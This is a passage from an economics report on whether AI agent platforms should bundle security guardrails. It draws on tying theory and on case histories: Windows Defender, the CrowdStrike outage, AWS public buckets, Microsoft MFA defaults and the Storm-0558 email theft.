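The platforms' behavior fits this motive only in part. AWS keeps its gateway on its own servers, as the model would predict, but it has made the Cedar rule language open source and accepts calls from agents hosted elsewhere. Microsoft also rents out servers, yet its Agent 365 manages agents on Amazon's and Google's servers, so its main aim there can hardly be to protect its compute. The model may fit better if the product Microsoft is protecting is its identity system, since Agent 365 gives customers another reason to keep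 that system.

Future sales can be a motive for tying even when the main product is essential. In the 2005 model, a monopolist ties its first version of a complement so that it, rather than its rival, sells the upgrade. Renting removes this motive because the monopolist can collect the later profit by changing the rent. Cloud compute is rented, so the argument applies to agent platforms only where switching costs keep customers from leaving.

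### Price discrimination and wider bundles

Price discrimination means charging customers different amounts according to what they are willing to pay. Elhauge (2009) argues in *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory* that price discrimination makes ties harmful even when rivals keep most of the tied market. He argues that tying by a firm with market power generally raises its profit and hurts buyers unless cost savings offset the harm.

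Elhauge discusses a form of tying in which the seller lowers the price of the main product and charges more for the tied one, so customers who use the tied product heavily pay more in total. A printer maker that earns its profit on ink does this. An agent platform could likewise offer cheap hosting and charge a high price for each policy check. But a cloud company already bills for compute by use, so it has less need for a second usage-based charge, and AWS prices its checks too low for them to serve as one.

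Another form depends on customers valuing the products differently. Suppose a platform sells an identity service and a filter to three customers, and neither product costs anything to supply.

| Customer | Value of identity service | Value of filter | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 18 | 20 |

If the platform sells the two products separately, the best price for each is 10. Two of the three customers buy each product, so the platform earns 40. If it sells only the bundle, at 20, all three customers buy it and the platform earns 60. The gain is unusually large because the customers' tastes are exactly opposed.

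Nalebuff (2004), in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, considers gains of this kind small compared with bundling's effect on newcomers. In the example of the three customers, a start-up that sells only a filter can undercut the separate price of 10, win B and C, and earn almost 20. If the platform sells the bundle for 15, each customer is 5 better off buying it, so B will switch to the start-up only if its filter costs less than 5, and C only if it costs less than 13. The start-up then earns most by selling to C alone for just under 13. If entering the market costs 15, it stays out.

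The platform earns 45 with this bundle. Without it, the platform would have to sell each product for 7.50 to keep a newcomer out of either market, and would earn only 30. Nalebuff considers the bundle an effective barrier because it protects both products without requiring a low price on each.

His argument applies when a company has market power in both products and a newcomer sells only one of them. These conditions fit a suite of guardrails better than compute bundled with a guardrail. Microsoft, for example, combines identity, threat detection and data protection in its agent security, so a start-up with a good filter would have to persuade customers to pay for it on top of the suite. Specialist firms could respond by selling a joint package, but they would first have to make their products work together.

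### The efficiency reply

A tie that hurts a rival may still be worthwhile if supplying the two products together makes them cheaper or better. A host can save its customers the work of connecting a separate gateway, signing another contract and finding out which supplier caused a fault.

In the first example, such savings must exceed 3 per customer for the tie to leave buyers and sellers better off as a group. When the products are sold apart, compute and the rival's guardrail are worth 130 together. After the guardrail's cost of 5 and the rival's fixed cost of 7, buyers and sellers share 118. With the tie, and the rival gone, they share 115 plus whatever joint supply saves. But the platform gains from any saving, even one below 3, because it can raise the price of the pair by that amount. If the saving is 2, the platform earns 117 instead of 115 and will choose the tie, although the total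 falls from 118 to 117.

Much of the saving may also be available without a tie. Carlton, Gans and Waldman quote Whinston's observation that software products can work together without being sold together, since customers can load a new feature's code separately. The benefit of joint sale must then come mainly from sparing customers the trouble of obtaining and installing the feature, or from lower distribution costs. A guardrail that is on by default and easy to replace saves them the same trouble. This does not apply to isolation between customers, which only the host can provide.

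The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot made another efficiency argument in 1838. His example was brass, which is made from fixed proportions of copper and zinc. If one monopolist sells the copper and another the zinc, each raises its price without considering the sales the other loses, so brass costs more than if one company sold both metals. Cournot wrote that a merger of the two monopolists "will also work for the interest of consumers", as translated in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* (Salinger, 2008).

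Suppose one company sells compute, another sells the only guardrail, and every customer needs both. Neither company has any costs. If the combined price is P, 120 − P customers buy. Each company does best by charging 40 when the other charges 40, so customers pay 80, 40 of them buy, and each company earns 1,600. If one company cut its price to 20, sales would rise to 60, but its profit would fall to 1,200 while the other's rose to 2,400, so neither will cut its price alone. A single owner would charge 60 for the pair, sell to 60 customers and earn 3,600, compared with the 3,200 the two companies earn together.

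Divided ownership raises the price by a third in this example. According to *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022), the American engineer Charles Ellet reached the same figure for canals and railways in 1839. The increase grows with the number of sellers. If compute and the five kinds of guardrail came from six separate monopolists, customers would pay about 103 and only 17 would buy. A lower price can also make agents safer overall, because more customers can afford protection.

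Kadner-Graziano points out in *A New Merger Tool Protects Consumers from Limits of the Cournot Effect* that the argument assumes both suppliers are monopolists. If several firms sell similar guardrails at close to cost, a single owner has little excess margin to remove. The market for policy checks may already be like this, since any firm can check whether a refund exceeds a limit. Linnemer also cites work by Rey and Tirole showing that independent sellers can solve the problem with voluntary price caps alone.

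Cournot's reasoning supports setting the prices of compute and guardrails together. It gives a platform no reason to make its guardrail unusable on other companies' servers or to keep outside guardrails off its own servers.

### More compute sold and a safer name

A platform can also profit from a free guardrail if it persuades customers to run more agents. In AWS's customer-service example, the checks and gateway calls would add $300 a month to the server bill. If half of the server revenue were profit, AWS would break even on giving them away once the customer bought about $600 more compute a month, an increase of 9 per cent. This works only if security worries are what keep customers from running more agents. Free checks will not persuade a company that is waiting for better models or cheaper servers.

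The desire to sell more compute can lead a platform to technically tie its security features to its own servers, even if it doesn't want to harm independent security firms. A free guardrail that worked on every cloud would also help competing clouds sell compute, at its owner's expense. The owner could avoid this by restricting the guardrail to its own servers or by charging customers who use it elsewhere. AWS charges for policy checks wherever the agent runs, so it doesn't need a tie to recover their cost.

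Reputation also gives a platform a reason to protect customers who would not pay for protection themselves. When an attacker hijacks an agent, customers and newspapers may blame the company that hosts it, even if the fault was in a rule the customer wrote or a filter the customer bought from someone else. Because an incident can frighten other customers away, the host may consider some harm to third parties that the agent's owner would ignore.

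Reputation justifies a tie only if outsiders have trouble telling who was at fault and the platform's own guardrail is at least as good as the alternatives. If only the first condition holds, the platform can require every agent to run behind a guardrail that passes its tests and let customers choose the supplier. A platform that insists on its own guardrail when an outside product stops more attacks puts its reputation at greater risk, so it must have another motive for the tie.

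## Antivirus built into Windows

Windows users first bought antivirus software, then could download Microsoft's for free, and finally got it switched on by default. Rival products stayed on sale throughout. This history lets us check whether a bundled security product reaches people who would otherwise have none, and whether its quality falls once it comes with the system.

### The dispute over the kernel

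Code that runs inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, can see and block almost anything else on the computer. Antivirus firms ran code there to catch malware, and some altered the kernel in ways Microsoft had not approved. Malware authors also altered it to hide their programs. Microsoft therefore added a feature to 64-bit Windows that shuts the computer down when it detects such a change.

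In 2006, as Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista, Symantec and McAfee, then the largest antivirus firms, protested its ban on altering the kernel. The ban would disable parts of their products along with malware, and Microsoft had just started selling its own security package, Windows Live OneCare. Under pressure from the European Commission, Microsoft kept the ban but agreed to give rivals documented interfaces to use instead. In 2009 it also promised the Commission that rival security products could use the same Windows interfaces as its own.

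### From a free download to a default

OneCare attracted few buyers, and in September 2009 Microsoft replaced it with Security Essentials, a free program that users had to install themselves. Firms such as Avast and AVG already offered free basic antivirus, so price was not the reason most unprotected users lacked it. Three years later, about a quarter of computers still had no up-to-date antivirus, according to Microsoft's *Malware Infections 5.5 Times More Likely Without Antivirus Software* (2013).

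Windows 8, released in October 2012, came with a full antivirus program called Windows Defender. According to Microsoft's *New infection rate data for unprotected computers*, Defender started when the owner first turned the computer on, and switched itself off if another antivirus product was running. If the owner turned it off, Windows showed a warning and offered to turn it back on.

Computer makers often preinstalled a trial version of a commercial antivirus product, which kept Defender off. When the trial ended, the product stopped updating and the computer had no working protection. According to Microsoft, more than half of unprotected Windows 8 computers were in this state. Windows 8.1 added a final prompt that directed owners back to a working product if they did not renew.

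Expired antivirus software gives little protection. SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software* gives infection rates for home computers with Windows 8 or 8.1 of 0.6 per cent with current antivirus, 2.2 per cent with expired antivirus and 2.4 per cent with none. About 10 per cent had expired software, so a group of 1,000 would include about 100 such computers, of which about 2.2 would be infected. If a working fallback cut their infection rate to 0.6 per cent, it would prevent about 1.6 of those infections.

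The same fallback took customers from Microsoft's rivals. The Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab complained about Windows 10 to Russia's competition authority in November 2016, and to the European Commission and Germany's competition authority in June 2017. MacSurfer's *Windows 10 security* recounts one of its objections, that Windows made it too easy for users to miss the notice that their antivirus subscription had expired. Microsoft admitted that it disabled other companies' antivirus products in some circumstances. In August 2017 it agreed to give rivals more time to test their products against new versions of Windows and to let them show their own renewal notices. Kaspersky then withdrew its complaints.

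These changes barely reduced safety. Customers whose antivirus subscriptions expired still got Defender, but only after the rival vendor had a fair chance to win a renewal. Kaspersky's dispute was mostly about how Microsoft managed Defender as the default, which Microsoft could fix without removing antivirus from Windows.

### How many more people the default protected

The best figures come from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which Windows Update delivers to more than a billion computers each month. The tool scans for selected malware and records whether antivirus from any company is running. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 15* (Batchelder, Blackbird and colleagues, 2013) counted a computer as always protected if its antivirus was active and up to date at all three monthly checks in a quarter. The share of computers always protected rose from 73.1 per cent in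 the third quarter of 2012 to 74.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2013. About 5 per cent of computers never had protection during a quarter, and the rest had it some of the time.

Windows 8 went on sale during that year, but too few people had it for the default to change the worldwide figure much. *Measuring the health of antivirus ecosystems* (Lalonde Lévesque, Somayaji and colleagues, 2015) used the same tool's records from June to September 2014. About 90 per cent of the computers sampled had an antivirus product, and about 88 per cent of those products were running with current updates, which puts monthly protection at roughly 79 per cent. The true gain over the earlier 74.7 per cent may be smaller than the difference suggests, because the earlier figure counted only computers that passed three checks in a row, while this one required a single check.

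The reasons computers were unprotected changed more clearly. Windows 7 did not include Security Essentials, and MacSurfer reports that unprotected Windows 7 computers mostly had no antivirus at all. On Windows 8, the main reason was an expired product. This is what one would expect if the default antivirus reached people who never installed their own, though it does not show how many such people there were. Microsoft's chart of these reasons covered only unprotected computers, and Microsoft did not publish their share of the total. ITPro Today's *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report (SIR) Volume 22 Highlights (Jan-Mar 2017)* (2017) points out that many news sites nevertheless read the chart as proof that over half of Windows 7 users had no security software.

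### How much protection was worth

Everyone who has compared protected and unprotected computers has found more infections on the unprotected ones, but the size of the gap varies widely. Batchelder and colleagues found that computers without antivirus were 7.1 times as likely to be infected as those that always had it, and computers protected for only part of the quarter were 6 times as likely. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues averaged infection rates over 126 countries and found a ratio of about 16. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2009 report by the security firm SurfRight in which the ratio was only 1.4.

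| Figures from | Infected, with antivirus | Infected, without antivirus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurfRight, 107,435 users over 55 days, 2009 | 32% | 46% | 1.4 |
| Microsoft, home computers with Windows 8 or 8.1, reported by SC Magazine | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4 |
| Batchelder and colleagues, quarterly, 2012–13 | 0.31–0.45% | 2.09–2.46% | 7.1 |
| Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, four months of 2014 | 1.33% | 21.43% | 16 |

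The figures differ partly because each group counted different things. SurfRight's users chose to scan their computers, perhaps often because they suspected an infection, which would raise both of SurfRight's figures. Microsoft's removal tool finds only certain kinds of malware. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues counted a computer as protected only if its antivirus worked for the whole four months.

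The comparisons also mix the effect of antivirus with differences between the people who have it and those who do not. Batchelder and colleagues note that some owners turn antivirus off to run programs it would block. Such owners would run into more malware than others even with protection on. Infection can also cause the lack of protection, because some malware disables antivirus software. A computer that was protected until an attack succeeded may then be recorded as unprotected and infected.

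Unprotected computers also tend to be in places with other problems. *National-level risk assessment* (Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, 2016) studied only unprotected computers and found infection rates from 1.4 per cent in the Åland Islands to 63.8 per cent in Ethiopia. Countries with less international internet capacity had more outdated antivirus and fewer computers with current Windows updates. Installing antivirus there would not fix the missing Windows updates or the slow connections.

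The same study provides the best evidence that default antivirus might help people who do not have it. Unprotected computers had fewer infections in countries where more of the other computers had antivirus, with a correlation of −0.83 across 186 countries. The link persisted in the 50 countries for which the researchers could also adjust for income, schooling, internet quality and national security policy. Malware may spread less when most computers resist it, as a disease does in a vaccinated population. But people in those countries may also be more careful. To test this, the researchers used smoking as a rough measure of how readily people take risks. Countries with more antivirus had slightly fewer male smokers after adjustment for schooling and national income, which weakly supports the carefulness explanation. The researchers call the vaccination effect a tenuous possibility.

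Together, these findings make it likely that Defender prevented many infections among people who would otherwise have installed no antivirus, though none of the ratios in the table measures how many. A stronger study would have enabled Defender by default on a random half of new computers and compared infection rates between the two halves.

### Did one dominant supplier make users less safe?

By 2014, Defender had not driven out its rivals, which would have left attackers with only one product to get past. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues counted 107 antivirus vendors in their 2015 study, and the largest had between 14 and 18 per cent of the computers with antivirus. The leading vendor in each country had about 30 per cent on average.

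The study also found that, after adjusting for other factors, infection rates were higher in countries where the leading vendor had a larger share. It suggests that a market dominated by one product may be more vulnerable to malware that the product misses. The evidence for this is thin. Without the adjustments, the correlation was only 0.15 and could easily have arisen by chance. The adjusted model also included an index of vendor diversity that fell almost exactly as the leading vendor's share rose, so the effects of the two were hard to separate. In that model, greater diversity was associated with more infections, though not conclusively, which is hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation.

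### Defender's test scores

Independent laboratories test antivirus products by exposing them to malware and counting what they miss. In late 2012, Security Essentials stopped about two-thirds of brand-new attacks in tests by AV-TEST, a German laboratory, while the average product stopped about nine-tenths. AV-TEST refused to certify it. In 2013 Holly Stewart, a manager in Microsoft's malware protection group, told the magazine PC Pro that the product was a baseline that other products should beat. She said Microsoft was putting more of its effort into finding new threats and sharing what it learned with rivals. Microsoft was content with a modest bundled product, which is close to what critics of bundling predict. Microsoft afterwards insisted that it still recommended its own antivirus.

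Microsoft also questioned how the laboratories scored products. It commissioned the *Customer Impact Report* (2013) from AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory. Staff of the two organisations later asked in *Does Prevalence Matter?* (Stewart, Blackbird and colleagues, 2015) whether a missed sample should count for more if it had hit more people. The question is fair. If one product misses a single virus that has infected 10,000 people, and another misses ten viruses that have infected one person each, an ordinary test ranks the first product higher, although it leaves far more people exposed. But Microsoft had an interest in the answer, because its product did badly under ordinary scoring.

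Microsoft's scores then improved. In the 2016 laboratory figures that the software engineer O'Callahan (2017) discusses, Microsoft's product stopped about 97 per cent of attacks and F-Secure's, the best, stopped about 99.9 per cent. By mid-2019 Defender had earned the maximum 18 points from AV-TEST, and it has scored at or near the maximum in most of the laboratory's later consumer tests.

Scores this close to 100 per cent are weak evidence of which product protects people better. O'Callahan argues that malware authors can keep changing a program until the leading products no longer detect it. If a fifth of real attacks used such programs, a figure he assumes for the sake of argument, and no product caught them, Microsoft would stop 77.6 per cent of attacks and F-Secure 79.9 per cent. Microsoft would then miss only about 11 per cent more attacks than F-Secure, compared with about thirty times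 as many in the laboratory's test.

Antivirus products can perform worse in everyday use than in laboratory tests. In their 2018 paper, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues gave 50 people laptops with a Trend Micro product and followed them for four months in 2011 and 2012. The product caught 95 threats and missed 20, a success rate of 83 per cent, compared with 98 and 99 per cent in laboratory tests from the same period. Most of the missed items were unwanted toolbars and advertising programs. If only the adware and one fake antivirus program count as misses, the rate rises to 92 per cent. Trend Micro paid for part of the study, which makes the unflattering result more credible. A later comparison by Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, working with Microsoft staff, found that the ranking of products changed with the age, gender and economic status of their users.

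Defender's history therefore fits the prediction of stagnation for a few years and contradicts it afterwards. One reason may be that Microsoft had not locked in its users. Anyone could install another product, and Defender would turn itself off. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues report in their 2015 study that about a third of users changed vendor within four months, but only 8 per cent of users with no infection did. These figures are hard to reconcile because nearly all users had no infection, though even 8 per cent in four months is a lot of switching.

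Rival products and testing laboratories also gave Microsoft a public standard to meet. A score of two-thirds looked bad because other products reached nine-tenths in the same test. AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test March 2016* (2016) used Microsoft's product as the baseline for judging what other products added, so each round showed how far the free option lagged. Microsoft also had its own reasons to improve, including a paid version of Defender for businesses, and the test scores cannot show how much each of these causes contributed.

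The default antivirus may also have put pressure on rivals' income, though free products from other firms did too. AV-Comparatives' *Security Survey 2013* (2013) found that the share of respondents using paid antivirus fell from two-thirds to just over half in a year, while the share using free products rose to over two-fifths. Rivals survived, many by selling to businesses.

### The CrowdStrike outage

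The worst failure of security software on Windows came from an independent supplier, CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a faulty update, which SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) describes as improperly tested. Part of CrowdStrike's product runs in the kernel, so the fault crashed the whole computer and not just the security software. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and technicians had to repair them one by one. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

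Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. The damage was great because CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organisations that many other people depended on. These customers had chosen the product in a competitive market, so choice between suppliers did not prevent a common failure. One successful independent firm can have enough important customers to cause such a failure.

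A bundled product can fail in the same way and affect more computers. *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, 2026) reports a flaw, RoguePlanet, that attackers could use to take full control of a computer through Defender itself. The flaw exposed millions of computers, though exposure does not mean they were compromised. Defender and CrowdStrike's product both need deep access to Windows, so a fault in either can do more harm than one in an ordinary program. Sending an update to a small share of customers first limits the damage if the update is faulty, whoever sells the product.

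### Moving security products out of the kernel

After the outage, Microsoft began building a way for security products to work outside the kernel. It made this Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Windows watches for events such as files changing, programs starting and system settings being edited, and passes them to the security product. The product runs like an ordinary application and can have Windows block those events. If the product crashes, Windows should keep running. Windows also has recovery mechanisms to restore the system if the product causes trouble at start-up.

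Sophos and Bitdefender plan to release their first products on the platform before the end of 2026. ESET and CrowdStrike plan to follow in early 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI in the first half of that year. Microsoft expects to have a preview version of Defender on the platform in the first quarter of 2027, later than some of its rivals' products.

Rivals have worried since the outage that Microsoft would use it as a reason to shut them out. ESET argued in 2024 that security products must keep the option of kernel access. Matthew Prince, head of the internet security firm Cloudflare, warned regulators that the world would be less secure if only Microsoft could provide effective protection. Microsoft has answered by consulting dozens of outside vendors on the design, and it promises "equal and transparent" terms in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*.

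So far, security vendors can use the platform without giving up kernel access. CrowdStrike says it will use the platform to augment its kernel-level protection, not to replace it. If Microsoft did close the kernel to other vendors, their products could see only the events that Microsoft made available through Windows. A firm that discovered a new kind of attack might then have to wait for Microsoft to add the relevant event before it could detect the attack. This would be a bigger handicap if Defender kept its kernel access. If Defender depended on the same interface, Microsoft would have a reason to fill any gaps, because they would weaken its own product too.

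### What carries over to agents

The strongest lesson for agent platforms is to turn guardrails on by default. Many computers went without antivirus even though it was available free for years, so a free guardrail that customers must find and attach will probably miss many of the agents that need it. The expired trials show that a platform also needs a fallback for when a customer's contract with an outside filter lapses. The platform should give the outside firm a chance to renew, then turn on its own filter.

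Default protection works better for some guardrails than for others. A virus is unwelcome on almost every computer, so Defender can protect people who never configure it. The same is roughly true of isolation, logs and filters for planted instructions. But a permission policy depends on the customer's business. One retailer may allow refunds below $500 while another allows none, so a permission gateway that took over from a lapsed rival without the customer's rules would have to block everything or apply rules that might be wrong.

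Agent guardrails are harder to compare than antivirus products. Microsoft's removal tool recorded infections on computers with any brand of antivirus, and laboratories could run every product on the same machine against the same malware. Comparing guardrails equally well would require counting incidents across platforms and testing products that may each run only on their owner's servers. Public attack tests such as AgentDojo provide a common set of attacks, but they don't provide monthly data from ordinary users as the removal tool did.

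The greatest difference between Windows and hosted agent platforms is the access that rivals have. The owner of a Windows computer can install a rival's antivirus even if Microsoft objects, and from 2006 onward regulators also helped rivals keep the interfaces they needed. On a hosted agent, a rival's guardrail usually depends on connections that the platform provides, such as those AWS offers for outside checks and filters. If a platform removed these connections, its customers would have no equivalent way to switch to a rival's product, and the platform would not face the kind of competition that accompanied Defender's improvement.

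## Cloud security defaults, paid tiers and free trials

A company that rents cloud services can change only the settings its vendor makes available, so the vendor strongly influences how well its customers are protected. Cloud vendors have turned some protections on for everyone, sold others in more expensive licences, and offered some free for a limited time.

### Who is responsible for what

Cloud vendors and their customers divide the work of security, which the industry calls shared responsibility. The vendor protects the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer decides who may sign in, which files outsiders can read and what its own programs may do. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare server has to update the operating system itself, but the vendor does this for a hosted email service. In the refund example, AWS has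 to keep the gateway working, and the retailer has to write the $500 limit.

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) describes the same division of responsibility for passwords. When a professor signs in to a university account, Microsoft may run the sign-in system, but the university's administrator decides whether a password is enough.

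Many attacks succeed through the parts of a cloud system that the customer is responsible for securing. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), which covers thousands of organisations that use Datadog's monitoring products, found that most cloud incidents began with stolen passwords or keys. The vendor still influences how secure these parts are, because it chooses the default settings. Amazon's service for managing large groups of programs, for example, leaves audit logs off until the customer turns them on. More than a quarter of the installations Datadog examined had no such logs.

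The US government has argued that this division leaves customers with too much responsibility. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) recommends that cloud vendors take responsibility for how secure their customers actually are. The Board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated major cyber incidents for the government.

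### Public storage buckets at AWS

AWS customers keep files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private by default, but customers often opened them to the whole internet by mistake, exposing medical records, voter lists and passwords.

Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021), in *Stratosphere*, searched for cloud storage buckets by guessing their names, much as an attacker guesses passwords. They found 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. Judging by file names, about one public bucket in ten held sensitive data. The problem was worst at Amazon and getting worse. Buckets updated in the past year were four times as likely to be vulnerable as those updated over the past ten years.

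AWS could have warned these customers sooner. When Cable and colleagues set up 35 vulnerable buckets, strangers began probing them within a day, but AWS took four months to send a warning. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes a similar eight-month test with 232 decoy buckets, in which AWS warned the researchers about only four.

AWS had already introduced a stronger remedy in 2018, called Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any rule that would open a bucket to the public. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 will automatically enable S3 Block Public Access* (2022), the setting was on by default for buckets that customers created by hand on the AWS website. It was not the default for buckets created by scripts and other programs until April 2023. Customers can still make a bucket public, but they have to turn the setting off first.

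The measured effect at AWS is small so far. Datadog found that the share of buckets with the block on public access rose from 73 to 79 per cent in the year to September 2024, but about 1.5 per cent of buckets were public in both years. Since a blocked bucket cannot be public, the public share of unblocked buckets must have risen from about 5.6 to 7 per cent. The block therefore seems to have spread mainly to buckets that were private anyway. It may still have prevented later mistakes, and some of the public buckets were probably public on purpose.

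Microsoft made a similar change to its Azure storage in November 2023, and the share of containers that were public fell from 5 to 2.6 per cent in a year. New private containers alone could explain this fall only if the total number of containers had grown by more than 90 per cent, so customers probably closed some old public ones too. Changes in which companies use Datadog may also have affected the figures.

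Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, reports that adoption of public access blocks was levelling off and that AWS's new default block did not cover buckets created before April 2023. CIO Dive reports that the security firm Tenable found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets in scans that ended in March 2025.

Customers leave even easy security improvements undone. Servers at AWS collect temporary credentials from an internal service, and attackers can exploit an older version of that service to steal them. Datadog found that 70 per cent of servers had used only the newer, safer version in the previous two weeks, but customers had set only 32 per cent to refuse the older one. They could apparently have protected another 38 per cent without disrupting anything.

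### Multi-factor sign-in at Microsoft

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft began offering it to organisations in 2014. *Introducing security defaults* (Weinert, 2020) reports that, even on Microsoft's most optimistic measure, only about 9 per cent of these organisations' users had ever encountered it by January 2020. Weinert, who worked on identity security at Microsoft, observed that small businesses were thinking about getting email to work and would not configure security until someone hacked them.

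In October 2019 Microsoft started turning on multi-factor authentication for new customer organisations, whatever licence they had. In the first few months, about 65,000 organisations received or chose the new settings, and only a few hundred opted out. Most of those that opted out did so to use Microsoft's more detailed access rules, so opting out did not necessarily make them less safe.

The default eventually reached more than 30 million organisations. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reports that these organisations suffered 80 per cent less account takeover than Microsoft's customer organisations overall. The comparison is observational, and newer organisations may attract fewer attacks, which would exaggerate the benefit. But the overall figure includes the protected organisations, so the gap between them and unprotected ones must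 be wider than 80 per cent.

Meyer and colleagues, who all worked for Microsoft, estimated the effect of MFA itself. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and the researchers used random samples to scale the results to all business accounts. Attackers took over an estimated 1.0071 per cent of accounts without MFA and 0.0079 per cent of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22 per cent. As with antivirus, people who use MFA may also be more careful in other ways.

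Another of their tests avoids much of this problem by looking at 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers already had the password and had tried to use it. MFA stopped all but about 113 of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed more often than Microsoft's sign-in app, but both stopped more than 98 per cent of attacks.

Microsoft only began extending the default to older customers in June 2022, starting with those that had never changed their security settings. It expected to protect another 60 million accounts. If those accounts faced the risk that Meyer and colleagues found for accounts without MFA, attackers would take over about 600,000 of them in five months. Even if the default prevented only half of these takeovers, a five-month delay would let attackers take over about 300,000 accounts that it would have protected.

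Microsoft was cautious because some old email programs cannot handle MFA, so a sudden change could cut employees off from their work. It began with organisations that no longer used such programs, and let administrators postpone the change for 14 days or refuse it. AWS gave customers four months' notice of its storage change because scripts that relied on public buckets would stop working. But both companies took about five years after first offering a protection to make it the general default for new customers or buckets.

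Microsoft later made MFA compulsory for Azure's management websites, starting in October 2024, according to Neowin's *Phase 2 of Azure mandatory MFA begins in October, Microsoft says* (2025). In October 2025 it began extending the requirement to the programs that administrators use to change their cloud resources, though customers could postpone this until July 2026.

### An email theft and the log that cost extra

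In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

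MFA could not stop this attack because Storm-0558 did not need to sign in. When a user signs in, Microsoft issues a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the email service accepts any pass with a valid signature. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so it could make its own passes. A flaw in the email service let the group use these passes to open government and business accounts too.

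The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June through an alert its security staff had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which flagged unusual activity in a log of who had opened which emails. Microsoft supplied this log only with its most expensive government licence, the G5. The department told Microsoft, which then identified the other 21 organisations. The log therefore helped to protect these organisations too, though few if any of them had it.

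Most victims would probably have missed the attack even with a free log. The State Department needed its staff as well as the log. They had three years of experience with unusual mailbox activity, and they investigated this alert even though earlier ones had been false alarms. The Review Board heard that few organisations studied the log in detail and that smaller ones would find it hard to do so.

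But they would have been able to find out afterwards what the attackers had read. Microsoft turned on the more detailed logging for known victims, but this recorded only activity from then on. The Commerce Department learned of its intrusion on 23 June. Microsoft first told it the attackers had taken data on 21 June, but later records showed they had been inside since 6 June. British investigators could not check Microsoft's account of earlier activity either, because the British victims had no such logs.

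Tests by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) indicated that Storm-0558 could not have read the emails without leaving entries in the log. Microsoft could therefore have had this evidence for every victim if it had kept the log for every customer.

Directions on Microsoft (2023), an independent firm that analyses Microsoft's products, noted that Microsoft was advising customers to check their logs as far back as April 2021. But even most holders of the top business licence could see back only to September 2022, and holders of the cheaper one only to June 2023.

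### The Review Board's verdict and Microsoft's answer

The Review Board concluded in March 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had intended to retire the stolen key in March 2021 but did not. It had also stopped replacing keys of this kind after a replacement contributed to a major outage, and it had not set up a system to replace them automatically or an alarm for old keys. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked.

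The Board also criticised what Microsoft told customers afterwards. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the group had obtained the key. It soon realised it had no evidence for a central part of this account, but did not correct the statement for six months. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the theft had happened.

Charging for the log affected how soon customers could discover the theft and how well they could investigate it, but it did not cause these failures. The Board recommended that vendors provide such security logs at no extra charge, record all access to customers' business data, including access by the vendor's own staff, and keep the records for at least six months.

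By then Microsoft had changed its policy. In July 2023, within weeks of discovering the theft, it announced that customers with standard licences would get detailed email logs and more than 30 other types of record previously reserved for premium customers. According to Redmondmag's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023), it also extended standard log retention from 90 to 180 days. Microsoft attributed the change to close work with customers and CISA. Satter, in *Microsoft to offer some free security products after criticism*, connects it to complaints that Microsoft was charging customers for protection against its own mistakes.

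A member of Congress had raised similar concerns in February 2021, asking Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether security was a profit centre. Smith replied that Microsoft was a for-profit company. The change also took time to reach customers. Microsoft was still moving records to the standard licence in May 2024, according to *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (arishojaswi, 2024). Organisations that had customised their mailbox logging had to add the new email records themselves (Microsoft, *New logs for Standard users*, 2024), so a free log could still be missing from some mailboxes.

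Microsoft responded to the wider criticism with a company-wide security programme, begun in November 2023, and a promise to put security first. Smith told Congress in June 2024 that Microsoft wanted every employee to look for problems and report them. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, credited the company with significant work on its old systems. These efforts do not show how much safer Microsoft's customers became.

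### The White House Offer

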